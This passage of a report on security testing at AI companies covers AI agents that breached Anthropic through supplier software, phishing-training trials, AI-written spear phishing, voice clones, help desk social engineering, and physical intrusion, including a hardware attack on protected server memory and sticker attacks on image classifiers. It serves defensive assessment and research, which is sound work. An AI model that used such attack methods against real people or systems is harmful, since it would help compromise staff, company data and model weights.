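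The 12-hour figure is also ambiguous. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to a supplier's. Both statements could be true if Cathedral counted the 12 hours from when it changed targets. If so, Anthropic's own software withstood the attack better than the headline suggests, but the whole effort still took only days.

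Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026) reports that Cathedral called the result a wake-up call for every American company, while Anthropic said the start-up had exaggerated the implications for national security. The safety of the weights does not settle how serious the result was, because RAND warned in its later study that valuable techniques can leak through chat messages, and the agents read chats about advanced models. Neither company has said whether those chats contained anything a competitor could use. Salary details could also help a recruiter choose whom to bribe.

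Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Post's invitation. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but also that connecting outside applications to company systems is hard for everyone.

The dispute about rules is harder to judge. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of not fully following the rules of its bug bounty, which rewards people who report flaws, and of not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral replies that it accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice. It also says it reported the flaws to Anthropic and to the software suppliers, which it has not named.

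Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes systems owned, operated or controlled by third parties, including service providers. The version on HackerOne in May 2026 contained the same exclusion. If the rules were unchanged in October and the suppliers ran the software on their own systems, the policy did not authorise the route that worked. It would be less clear whether the policy covered a supplier's product that Anthropic ran itself. The bounty rules also asked researchers to wait for written confirmation from Anthropic before revealing a flaw to anyone else. The press reports do not specify which rules Anthropic thinks Cathedral broke, so it is not possible to tell from the rules alone whether it did.

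The exclusion is reasonable, because Anthropic cannot authorise an attack on another company's servers, just as Iowa's court administration could not authorise one on a county's courthouse. But it also prevents the programme from testing a route that a thief would willingly use. DORA addresses this problem by requiring a financial firm to arrange for a supplier to take part when a test covers the supplier's systems. Several firms that share a supplier can sometimes test it together. An AI company could put a similar duty to take part into its supplier contracts.

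Anthropic says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it cut off access the same day, and that it has no evidence of anyone else exploiting the flaws. 凤凰网 adds that the company disabled the software until the suppliers had confirmed a repair. It is unclear how much of the activity the monitoring missed, and neither side has published a timeline from the first entry to the last. In a test with an agreed plan, the two sides would have been able to establish both from their logs.

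Each company has an interest in its version of events. Cathedral sells AI security tools and has contracts with at least three federal agencies, while Anthropic has customers to reassure and was already in conflict with the Trump administration over military uses of its models. Both accept, however, that a small team using AI agents got into an AI company's internal records through ordinary business software. A test of Claude could not have revealed that route.

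### Is it acceptable to deceive staff?

Cathedral's agents exploited software, but many tests in this field require testers to lie to people who have done nothing wrong and can't be asked for consent beforehand without spoiling the result. Researchers who deceive volunteers normally need an ethics board's approval and explain the deception afterwards. An employer that deceives its staff in a test may not need anyone's approval, and the staff can't easily withdraw.

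Some employers have sent staff phishing simulations, which are fake malicious messages, with lures that caused more anger than learning. In December 2020 the internet company GoDaddy sent one that promised a holiday bonus of 650 dollars. About 500 people who responded learned that they had failed and would have to repeat their security training. In August 2024 the University of California, Santa Cruz, sent one that warned of a case of Ebola on campus. Both organisations apologised.

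An employer that uses such lures risks losing its staff's trust in its messages, a risk that criminals don't face. People who have been fooled by a false health warning may hesitate over a real one. Defenders of these lures reasonably argue that criminals use them, so a test without them is too easy. But the employer learns little more than it would from a milder lure, because the remedy is much the same whether an employee gave away a password to claim a bonus or to receive a parcel. An organisation that wants to know whether a stolen password is enough to do harm can give the testers a password.

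Punishing people who fail a test can make the organisation less safe. Someone who has just opened a malicious attachment is often the first person able to raise the alarm. If they expect a warning or a lost bonus, they may keep quiet, which gives the attacker more time. NIST SP 800-115 advises using the results of social engineering tests to improve the organisation's security, not to single out individuals. This is a good reason to report roles and totals instead of names, although in a small team a role may still identify someone. If only one person at the insurer is responsible for the system prompt, for example, the control group should talk to that person before the report circulates.

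One objection to too much openness is that announced tests measure little. An employee who knows that a fake caller will phone on Tuesday will be careful that day, so the test will not show the company how employees behave on ordinary days. TIBER-EU keeps the defenders uninformed for this reason.

The objection applies to announcing the date and method, though, and much less to announcing that tests happen. An employer can tell staff when they join, and again every year, that it runs tests, which kinds of lure it never uses, what it records and who sees the results. It can also ask a staff representative to review the planned lures without revealing when they will be sent. This notice may make people slightly more careful all year, so the results may look a little better. If the employer keeps testing and gives the same notice every year, the results will reflect the conditions in which its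 staff actually work.

General notice is weaker than consent, since few people would refuse a job over it, but it does give staff a chance to object to the rules before anyone applies them. Any deception that remains is easier to justify when the organisation has no gentler way to learn the same thing. An assessor can find out whether the help desk has a rule for checking callers by asking to see it, but has to make a test call to find out whether staff follow it under pressure. Controlled studies are needed to measure how often staff fail and whether training helps.

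### Who acts on the findings?

Even a careful test achieves little if nobody fixes the weaknesses it finds, and a red team's place in the organisation affects whether anybody does. The evidence for this comes from *Organization Matters*, a study based on interviews with 17 people in China involved in red teaming generative AI. They tested models rather than staff or premises, but they dealt with managers and deadlines, as any red team does.

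Most of the testers tested late. Eleven described testing that began after developers had finished the software, and four described some testing that began just before release. A serious finding at that stage means expensive changes and a delay, which gives managers a reason not to want one. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the defenders should win, to avoid trouble later. Another tester found a way to pause the sensors connected to a weather prediction system. The defenders could not fix the flaw because it lay in the system's basic design, and furious managers ordered the team to stop its attacks.

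The red teams' low rank made this worse. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern who finds that a product backed by a director is unsafe has little power to insist on a repair.

Other weaknesses came from routine. Testers who knew how the developers had trained a model tended to look for faults where the developers expected them. A manager told one team to skip attacks already described online, assuming the engineers had dealt with them. That assumption is also a poor one for procedures, because a company may have a rule against an old trick that nobody follows. Some organisations aimed only to satisfy the regulator. An engineer at an online retailer said the company only wanted to avoid being the least compliant in its industry.

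The researchers recommend involving red teams throughout development, when changes are cheaper and criticism is less threatening. But their own interviews suggest that testers who work closely with developers may start to think like them. A company can reduce this risk by having one group question the design early on, as Majumdar and colleagues propose, and having testers who had no part in those discussions attack the finished system. The independent team in CA-8's enhancement fills the second role.

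The interviews show how findings get buried but not how often. The participants averaged 26 years old, more than half had under a year's experience of red teaming, and nobody counted how many of their findings led to repairs. Senior testers might report different experiences. The pressure to bury findings could also be stronger in tests of people and procedures, because a finding about a help desk or an approval routine reflects on a manager as well as on a product.

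Under DORA, the repair plan goes to an authority outside the firm, which makes it harder for a boss who wants the defenders to win to suppress a result. A company without such a supervisor could have its red team report to a board committee rather than to the head of the product. It could also decide before the test who must answer each finding and by what date, and who may accept a risk instead of fixing it.

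## How often can staff be deceived, and does training help?

In a trial of almost 20,000 healthcare employees, between about 2 and 31 per cent clicked on a fake malicious link, depending on the message, and training made little difference. The best evidence comes from hospitals, universities and ordinary companies rather than AI developers. This evidence is still stronger than most evidence about tests of people, because several employers randomly chose which staff to train.

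### The San Diego trial

In 2023 UC San Diego Health sent each member of staff a simulated phishing message roughly once a month for eight months, using ten different messages in all. Anyone who clicked on the link failed. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed the results for 19,789 full-time employees.

The employer randomly divided its staff into five groups of about 3,950. Four groups saw training material as soon as they clicked, a common practice called embedded training. Two of these groups got a page of advice and two got an interactive exercise with questions. In each pair, one version was general and the other discussed the message the employee had just fallen for. The fifth group saw only an error page. Every message went to people in all five groups, so differences in difficulty between messages could not distort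 the comparison.

On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. The difference is too consistent to be chance, but too small to hinder an attacker much. If untrained staff fail 11.7 per cent of the time and trained staff 10 per cent, an attacker who wants a 95 per cent chance of at least one click must write to 25 untrained people or 29 trained ones.

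Employees also had to take an online security course every year. Those who had just finished it failed about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier. This result is weaker because there was no untrained group, so the comparison would miss any lasting benefit people got from taking the course the first time.

Few people paid attention to the embedded training. Depending on the format, staff closed the page immediately in 37 to 51 per cent of sessions, and they completed 24 per cent of sessions overall. Those who completed an interactive exercise later had 19 per cent lower odds of failing than people who received one but didn't finish it. But staff chose whether to finish, and those who did may already have been more careful with email.

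Ho and colleagues argue that this kind of selection can't be the whole explanation, because people who completed the static pages did no better than those who didn't. However, finishing an exercise meant answering every question. Staff completed 32.6 per cent of sessions with the general page but only 15.6 per cent with the general exercise, so those who finished the exercise may have been a more careful minority. Comparing everyone who was offered each format avoids this problem, and on that comparison the four kinds of training performed about equally.

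### When training backfires

An earlier trial by researchers at ETH Zurich found that training could make staff easier to deceive. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months. The company sent each of them eight simulated phishing emails and showed a voluntary training page to half of those who failed. The half assigned to training took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password on a fake site, which was 27 per cent more than the 2,155 taken by the other half.

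A false sense of security might explain this. In a questionnaire after the trial, 43 per cent of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40 per cent agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, though, and not all of them remembered the page.

The Zurich group's next trial, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), was more encouraging. Among 4,554 employees, embedded training reduced later failures. But a short notice warning of consequences worked at least as well, which suggests that people benefited from the reminder rather than the lesson. Neither mandatory training for the most susceptible employees nor rewards for reporting helped. The trial lasted only six weeks, so it cannot show how long a reminder works.

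In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) found that training had no significant effect on clicks or reports among 12,511 staff at an American financial technology company. The results of these trials range from moderate harm to a small benefit, and none shows the large improvements that companies often expect.

### What a failure rate measures

The choice of message affects the failure rate far more than training does. In San Diego, 1.8 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook account, while 30.8 per cent clicked on one about holiday policy. A message on the similar subject of enrolling for benefits had a failure rate of 7.6 per cent. An employer could cut its failure rate by 94 per cent by switching from the holiday message to the Outlook one, even if staff had learned nothing.

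For the same reason, an average across many studies is a poor benchmark. Sommestad and Karlzén (2019) combined 48 papers in *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility* and found an average of 21 per cent. An organisation where 10 per cent of staff are deceived may have careful staff, or it may have sent an unconvincing message.

Even a low failure rate can leave a high chance that someone will fail. If each of *n* people independently fails with probability *p*, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is 97.4 per cent for 200 employees with a failure rate of 1.8 per cent, and 97.5 per cent for ten employees with a failure rate of 30.8 per cent. An attacker who needs only one click can therefore do about as well with the less persuasive message by sending it to 20 times as many people.

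Employees don't act independently. Someone who spots a fake may warn the rest of the office, which makes the true chance lower than the formula predicts. A click alone also doesn't give the attacker access, although in the 2022 Zurich trial nearly three quarters of clicks led to a dangerous action. These corrections matter less as the attacker keeps trying. Over the eight months in San Diego, 56 per cent of staff failed at least once.

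Some employers respond by retraining the people who click. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 campaigns that a university ran on 19,341 staff between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked on one message clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for everyone else. The researchers attribute most of this gap to lasting differences between people rather than to any effect of the previous click. But people who click are a minority each time, so they account for only about a quarter of the clicks in the next campaign. Retraining only them would miss the people responsible for the other three quarters.

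### Two better measures

The failure rate is still useful for comparing two groups that receive the same message at the same time. But a red team can better judge how well an organisation would withstand an attack by checking how quickly someone reports the message and what an attacker could reach through one deceived employee.

Staff are fairly good at reporting suspicious emails. The company in the 2022 Zurich trial added a button for doing so. About 10 per cent of the reports of simulated phishing emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if 100 employees received the same message, between 8 and 25 would report it, and one report would very likely arrive within five minutes. They had to estimate this because the company sent its simulations at random times instead of all at once.

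Employees kept using the reporting button throughout the 15 months. In the last five months, their reports would have revealed 252 real phishing campaigns. About two thirds of reports were correct, and an automatic filter sorted out most of the rest, leaving the IT department with one to two emails a day to examine. A quick report only helps if someone then deletes the message from other inboxes and blocks the link. A test should therefore record the time to the first report and the time from that report to the removal of the message.

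Testers can start with a working account, a leg-up that TIBER-EU allows, to find out what an attacker could reach by deceiving one person. The result then doesn't depend on how persuasive the testers' message was. At the insurer, a claims reviewer's account might expose customers' files. An attacker with the account of whoever maintains the system prompt could change how the assistant treats every claim, unless a second person has to approve the change.

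### What AI has changed

A small 2024 experiment suggested that AI could write targeted phishing emails as well as human experts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 volunteers who expected to receive marketing emails. An AI tool searched the web for information about each target and wrote a personal message, and 54 per cent of recipients clicked. The click rate was also 54 per cent for human experts' messages, compared with 56 per cent for AI messages with human help and 12 per cent for ordinary spam. Each group had only about 25 people, so a true rate anywhere from roughly 35 to 72 per cent could have produced the 54 per cent result. The experts were also at a disadvantage, because they wrote one message for their whole group while the AI tailored each message.

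In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing messages to 7,741 staff at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. Ten per cent of recipients clicked on personalised messages written by AI, compared with 3.7 per cent for generic messages written by AI and 4.1 per cent for generic messages written by a human. A senior researcher also wrote 100 personalised messages, spending seven minutes on each, and 24.2 per cent of recipients clicked.

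Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate. *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from BIFOLD, where some of them work, reports a factor of 2.4. A fairer comparison gives a smaller increase. The researchers could send personal messages only to people with information about them online, and those people were also more likely to click on generic messages. Among them, about 7 per cent clicked on the AI-written generic message and 5 per cent on the human-written one. Compared with these rates, personalisation multiplied clicks by between 1.5 and 2. This is a rough estimate, because only about 300 of these people received each generic message.

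Other features of the experiment probably made the AI look weaker than it is. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming. The researchers also used small models that ran on their own hardware and were far less capable than today's best. Better models could well match the human writer.

The larger change is in cost. The AI's messages cost about three cents each, or 30 cents per click, while the human needed roughly half an hour of skilled work per click. Attackers used to reserve personalized messages for valuable targets, but at these prices they can send one to everyone in an organization, including contractors and junior editors.

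More detail doesn't always make a message more convincing. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues showed 180 American workers AI-written messages with four levels of detail about their jobs. With each extra level, the odds that participants said they would click rose by 28 per cent, but wrong or vague details made them suspicious. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), readers found more personal AI messages less suspicious. Participants in both studies only rated messages, so the results help explain what makes a message believable but not how many people would click at work. In Braunschweig, the staff with the most information online were the least likely to click on the AI's personal messages. The models had turned their long profiles into vaguer emails.

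Personalised messages may also weaken the defence that worked well in Zurich. When 100 people receive the same email, one report is enough for the security team to find the other 99 copies. If every message is different, the team has to look for something the messages share, such as the sender's name or the address of the fake site. Czybik and colleagues reused sender names, which they say would have exposed their campaign, but a more careful attacker could vary those too.

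### Cloned voices and invented employees

AI can now imitate a particular person's voice well enough to fool most listeners. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, played people pairs of recordings. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners judged both to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time. They recognised an AI-generated voice as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An employee who takes an urgent call from a manager may do worse than these listeners, because the employee is thinking about the request rather than the voice.

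A faked video call can deceive someone who is already suspicious. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a secret transaction and suspected phishing. The employee then joined a video call with what appeared to be the finance director and several colleagues, but they were all fakes. Reassured by the call, the employee transferred about $25 million to the criminals.

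An attacker can also apply for a job. In July 2024 KnowBe4, which sells security training and supplied the annual course in San Diego, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean worker as a software engineer for its internal AI team. The applicant used a stolen American identity and a photograph altered with AI, and passed a background check and four video interviews. The company noticed when his laptop began loading malicious software, and isolated it within about half an hour. KnowBe4 says it lost no data, partly because new employees had little access.

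In July 2025, in a similar case, a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona resident, to more than eight years in prison for helping North Korean workers get jobs at over 300 American companies. Such incidents show that the method works, but not how often employers catch fake applicants before hiring them. An AI developer could measure this by sending its own recruiters a few fake applicants, with the knowledge of someone senior in personnel.

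### The Clorox help desk

An attacker who can't deceive an employee can call the help desk and pretend to be one. A lawsuit by Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, quotes the telephone calls from one such attack. On 11 August 2023, someone called Clorox's help desk, which the IT company Cognizant ran, and claimed to be an employee who couldn't log in. According to Clorox, the agent gave the caller a new password without checking who they were.

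The help desk also reset the caller's multi-factor authentication (MFA), the second proof of identity meant to make a stolen password useless. The caller then used the same trick to take over the account of a second employee, who worked in IT security. Clorox says the attack cost it about $380 million.

Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it only for a narrow help desk service, which it performed reasonably, and that it was not responsible for Clorox's cybersecurity. Clorox says it had given the help desk a procedure for checking callers. Both companies are making these claims in a legal dispute. If Clorox is right, the weakness was in what the agents did rather than in the written procedure. A phishing simulation sent to Clorox's own staff would not have revealed that weakness, but a single test call to the help desk might have.

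### Is training worth the money?

Companies that sell training report much better results than the trials show. According to ITPro's *Employee phishing training is working*, KnowBe4's 2025 figures show average failure rates falling from about a third to 19 per cent after three months of training. But a change in the messages or the staff could produce the same fall. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 69 studies, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, Leiden University researchers found that training significantly improves knowledge and attitudes but changes behaviour only minimally.

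A reduction of 1.7 percentage points from training means 340 fewer clicks per campaign in an organisation of 20,000 people. That helps little against an attacker who needs only one account to get inside, because some 2,000 other people still click. It would matter more if each click did separate damage, as it might if criminals were stealing from employees one by one.

The case for teaching people to report is stronger. Hydari and colleagues found that when the page shown after a click urged staff to report suspicious emails, the tendency to click again largely disappeared. Pages that pointed out the warning signs in the email slightly increased it. This evidence is suggestive at best, because each page appeared with only one message and the study covered only 17 campaigns. Ho and colleagues did not measure whether training made staff report faster, so their trial may have missed a benefit.

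Some safeguards work even when people are fooled. The best established is phishing-resistant login, which uses a hardware key or a passkey stored on a phone or computer. When an employee registers with a site, the device creates a secret that it will use only for that site's web address. At each login the site sends a fresh challenge, and the device uses the secret to sign it. A fake site has a different address, so the device won't produce a signature that the real site would accept. A code sent by text message doesn't protect against this, because the employee can type it into the fake site and the attacker can immediately use it on the real one.

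An attack on the internet company Cloudflare in July 2022 tested this. At least 76 employees received text messages with a link to a fake login page, and three entered their passwords. Cloudflare required hardware keys, so the attackers couldn't log in. Twilio, a communications company, suffered a very similar attack at about the same time and lost data belonging to some of its customers. The two incidents fit the technical explanation well, though they are not a controlled trial. Ho and colleagues also recommend hardware keys, along with password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site, but they tested neither.

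Better filters would help as well, but there is less evidence for them. The university's filter in Braunschweig flagged only one of 3,949 emails. Heiding and colleagues used an AI model that detected 97 per cent of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. However, they tested it on only 18 legitimate emails, so the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 15 per cent, which would be too high for office use.

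Phishing-resistant login doesn't stop an employee from opening a malicious attachment or making a payment at the request of someone posing as a manager. It also fails if the help desk will register a new login key for anyone who calls. A call-back rule like the one suggested earlier for the help desk covers some of these gaps, if staff also call the requester back on the directory number before making unusual payments. Calling back defeats even a perfect imitation of the finance director's voice if the real director answers. The same rule works when a stranger asks in person for an office key.

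The case for call-back rules rests on reasoning and incidents like Arup's, not on trials like the one in San Diego. An attacker can get round the rule by first changing the number in the directory or taking over the person's phone line. The Clorox case suggests that staff may also ignore a checking rule altogether, so the software should refuse a reset until the agent has recorded the call-back.

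An organisation with a limited budget should therefore buy hardware keys before more phishing courses, and keep general training short and focused on how to report. It can use the time saved to train the few people whose mistakes would do the most harm. For example, a help desk of ten agents is small enough for every agent to practise refusing a persuasive caller, and testers can ring a month later to check whether they still refuse.

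## What can someone do with access to the building or the hardware?

Someone inside a building can see, hear or take things that no login protects, and someone who can open a server may be able to bypass its encryption. Offices mainly expose an AI company's conversations and know-how, while data centres expose the model weights. Where a model is deployed, an intruder can alter its inputs. AI companies publish almost nothing about tests of their premises, so the evidence comes from a pending criminal case, a university experiment and tests of guards at government buildings.

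### Offices

Several of the routes on RAND's lists, such as reading a whiteboard or overhearing a meeting, take only a few minutes in the right room. An unlocked computer may be even more useful, because a visitor can use it with its user's access without stealing a password or calling the help desk.

Testers usually start at the street and work inwards. At the entrance, they see whether they can follow an employee through the door, and whether reception checks a visitor's story with the person they claim to be meeting. Inside, they note whether the host stays with the visitor or lets them find their own way out. A tester without a badge can then sit at an empty desk and record how long it takes someone to ask who they are. Testers also note whether anyone reports them afterwards, since a stranger who gives a plausible answer and walks away can otherwise try again on another floor.

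Much of the work needs no deception. The assessor can compare the visitor book with the badges that reception issued and collected, or look for a badge that opened a door while its owner was on holiday. They can also check whether anyone keeps a list of the equipment that belongs in each meeting room. Without one, a cleaner or technician who sees an unfamiliar device behind a screen can't tell whether it belongs there.

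### Data centres

A data centre has fewer visitors than an office, but it needs frequent repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed about 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Not every fault required a visit, but a technician at an open rack is an ordinary sight there.

Encryption protects the weights less well from that technician than from a hacker. A company can encrypt the files on its drives, but the chips have to decrypt them to run the model. Some processors also encrypt their memory so that even the building's owner can't read it. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built a device for under 1,000 dollars that sits between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract secret keys from fully updated machines, and could then fake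 the proof that an AI program was running in protected mode. This was a laboratory demonstration by specialists. RAND's weakest attacker could afford the equipment but would lack the skill and the access to the server.

Drives remain a risk after they leave the building. In 2022 Morgan Stanley's wealth management business agreed to pay 35 million dollars to settle charges by the US securities regulator. The firm had hired a moving company with no experience of destroying data to get rid of thousands of drives and servers, and some were auctioned online with customers' data still on them. An AI developer's old drives could hold checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save at intervals during training so they can resume after a fault.

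An assessor can test disposal by picking 20 drives at random from the purchase records and tracing each one to a rack, a storeroom or a certificate of destruction. The assessor can also sample entries in the maintenance log and match each one to a repair request. Escorts deserve more scrutiny than they usually get, because an escort who stands at the end of the aisle satisfies the escort rule but can't tell whether the technician replaced one part or two. An assessor can test the guards by arriving with a convincing reason for an unscheduled visit. Assessors should use a disused rack for any test that involves touching equipment, because a mistake on a live one could interrupt a training run.

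### Places where the AI works

Cameras, sensors and kiosks often stand unguarded where anyone can reach them, so an intruder may not need to break into anything. Turning a security camera towards a wall deprives the model of useful images, and a false sensor reading can lead to a wrong output even when the model is working perfectly. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) stuck black and white stickers on a stop sign and never touched the computer. An image classifier then misread the sign in about 85 per cent of frames filmed from a moving car. The classifier was small by today's standards, so the figure is weak evidence about current models.

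Suppose the insurer puts tablets in repair garages so that customers can photograph damage for the claims assistant. A garage owner who wants to inflate invoices is alone with the tablet every evening. Testing the model on clean photographs would not cover this risk, so an assessor would check whether the tablet still shows the last customer's claim, whether its ports are covered, whether the insurer would notice a replacement device, and whether garage staff would leave someone posing as a tablet technician alone with it.

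### The recorder at OpenAI

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco, reportedly during a routine sweep. It was in a USB port on the back of a television, wrapped in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI told the FBI, which arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan on 9 October. Alfozan is a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him only with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed him on the day of his arrest and that he pleaded not guilty on 6 November.

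The court has yet to decide who put the recorder there. According to the Department of Justice's summary of the complaint, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), it was installed on about 28 September. The room had no camera then. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded Alfozan near the room about six times that month, although he was not authorised to use it. OpenAI then added a camera, which allegedly filmed him looking behind the television on 5 October.

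Prosecutors allege that security staff searched a bag he had left unattended that day and found a second recorder. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) adds that he later collected the bag from lost property and reported some belongings missing, but not the recorder. Prosecutors also allege that he used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms and executives' calendars, and that someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask about building and encrypting a recorder.

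The motive is unknown. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that a Saudi royal had tried to recruit Alfozan for a new AI venture. Prosecutors say the Saudi government paid for one-way tickets for Alfozan's wife and son, and that a member of the Saudi military later rebooked them. His lawyers reply that the member of the military is a relative by marriage and that Alfozan's wife left because of a visa problem.

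On 24 November Judge Alex Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence says prosecutors have conceded that they found no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or acted as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors object that the defence is treating their investigation as finished when it isn't, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026). The trial is due to start in January 2027.

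Nobody has publicly established whether the device recorded a meeting or whether anyone listened to a recording. OpenAI says it has no indication that the engineer improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data, but that statement doesn't cover anything the executives said aloud.

### What the case suggests about inspections

If the dates are right, OpenAI found the recorder about two days after someone planted it. That is fast, but a single discovery can't show how well the company's inspections work. Even if the company swept only every four weeks, it would find about 7 per cent of devices within two days, assuming it missed none, because some would happen to be planted just before a sweep. The public also hears only about the devices that somebody finds.

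The average time a device stays in place depends on the interval between sweeps, *T*, and the chance that a sweep finds it, *q*. If the device is planted at a random moment, the first sweep comes half an interval later on average, and each sweep that misses it adds a full interval, so the average is *T*(1/*q* − 1/2). With a sweep every 28 days that never misses, the average is 14 days. If each sweep has a 50% chance of finding the device, the average rises to 42 days. Weekly sweeps with the same 50% chance would bring it down to 10.5 days, so frequent sweeps can find a device sooner than rare ones, even if they are less thorough.

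A company can estimate *q* by having its red team hide dummy recorders. It should vary the hiding places and not tell the searchers when the tests will happen. An attacker who knows when sweeps take place can plant a device just after one or remove it before the next, so sweep dates should be irregular and few people should know them.

Entry controls are harder to judge when the suspect is an employee. Alfozan's job gave him a reason to be in the building, so checks at the front door would not have stopped him. The relevant barrier was the one around the conference room, and the published accounts don't explain how anyone without permission could have got in. The door may have been unlocked. A rule limiting who may enter a room protects little if any badge opens the door. An assessor can check this in a minute by asking a willing employee who isn't allowed in to try their badge.

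Cameras seem to have helped mainly after someone found the recorder in the meeting room. Until then, footage of an engineer walking past the room six times in a month gave little reason for suspicion. A camera in the room, or a record of who opened its door, would have given investigators better evidence, but would have taken some privacy from the people who meet there.

OpenAI described the device as sophisticated, but TechSpot identifies it as a thumb-sized circuit board that sells for $13.99. If the allegations are true, most of the effort went into the year or so of legitimate employment beforehand.

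OpenAI also had to decide how to handle a suspect who still worked there. Human Resources Director's *OpenAI engineer charged with bugging executive conference room* (2026) reports that the company coordinated with the FBI and withdrew his access in stages to avoid disrupting the investigation. Revoking a suspect's access immediately limits further damage but warns them, while waiting may produce better evidence but risks another leak. Staff could rehearse this choice in a tabletop exercise.

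According to AsiaOne, five people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI employees had warned about weak security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. The discovery of the recorder doesn't settle this disagreement, because it is evidence about room inspections, while many of the warnings were about how much code and research employees could read.

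### Would staff hand over a key?

*The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2015) found that 37.0 per cent of staff who had been warned about social engineering gave a stranger their office key, compared with 62.5 per cent of those who had not. Thirty-one people playing the offender visited 118 employees in their offices at the University of Twente in the Netherlands and asked for the key, following a script. The researchers had chosen about half of the employees at random to receive information about social engineering beforehand.

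The 25.5-percentage-point difference is far larger than the effect of phishing training in San Diego, but the results conflict less than they seem to. With groups this small, the true difference could be anywhere from about 8 to 43 points. The warning also concerned a request that office workers rarely get, whereas the hospital staff were already used to phishing emails and training. Each employee in Twente faced only one visit, while the San Diego trial lasted eight months.

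The benefit may fade quickly. In a later experiment, *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (2016), Bullée and colleagues had callers ask 48 employees to download software from an untrusted website. About 46 per cent of those who had received no warning complied, compared with 9 per cent of those warned one week earlier and 55 per cent of those warned two weeks earlier. Each warned group had only about a dozen people, so the exact rates are unreliable, but an annual security talk looks like a poor defence against either trick.

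Half of the visitors in the key experiment also tried to appear authoritative, which made no significant difference. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. People may also have handed over keys out of ordinary helpfulness, in which case a visitor would not need to appear authoritative.

An AI company's staff may be more suspicious than university employees, and many of the company's doors open with badges instead of keys. The company can cancel a badge in seconds, which it can't do with a key, and the door system records each use. But the use is recorded under the owner's name even when someone else is holding the badge. A borrowed badge may also open far more than one office. I would expect fewer than 37 per cent of researchers at a frontier laboratory to lend theirs, but no published test has measured the rate.

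 As with phishing, an attacker can also keep asking until someone agrees, unless somebody raises the alarm after the first request.

### Would guards find a hidden object?

*Federal Protective Service* (2025) reports that contract guards at US federal buildings missed prohibited items in about half of 27 covert tests in 2024. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, tried to carry a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife into 14 buildings. In 2009, GAO investigators got bomb components past the guards at all ten buildings they tried.

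These were authorised tests of guards on duty, which makes them better evidence than experts' opinions. But GAO didn't choose the buildings at random, so the results don't give a failure rate for all federal buildings. Even if the 27 tests had been a random sample, the true failure rate could have been anywhere from roughly 30 to 70 per cent.

Guards at an AI office would probably find a recorder harder to spot than a baton, because a small circuit board on an X-ray screen looks like something any engineer might carry. Most offices don't search bags anyway, and few researchers would accept searches.

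Screening is easier at a data centre that bans personal electronics from the server halls, because guards only have to notice a device, not work out what it does. A data centre also has fewer people to search. But it has to search them on the way out, when stolen drives are a greater concern than weapons, and GAO's tests covered only searches on the way in. Many data centres use contract guards too, so a developer should ask for the results of covert tests at its own site before relying on the guards there.

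### What the data-centre standards leave out
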